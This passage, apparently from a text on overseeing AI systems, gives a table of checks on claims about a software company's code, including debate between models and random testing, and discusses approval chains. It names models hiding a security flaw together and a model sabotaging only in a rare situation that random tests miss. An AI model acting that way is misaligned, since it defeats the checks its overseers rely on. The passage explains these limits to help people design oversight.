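These methods suit some of the questions an overseer faces much better than others. The table gives examples from the software company.

| Claim | Suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof about the program is valid | a proof-checking program tests every step | the formal statement may not match what people meant |
| The program gives the right output for at least 99 percent of ordinary inputs | random tests with known answers | the tests may not resemble later use |
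| The change contains no security flaw | debate, if one model can find and show the flaw | neither model may find it, or both may hide it |
| The change is a good design | comments from a critic | people may not agree on what counts as good |

The third kind of claim matters most in an approval chain. Model A can test by sampling whether model B behaves well in nearly all ordinary tasks. But a single rare situation could make the claim "B will never sabotage the company" false, and random tests would probably miss that situation even if B behaved the same way under test as in use.
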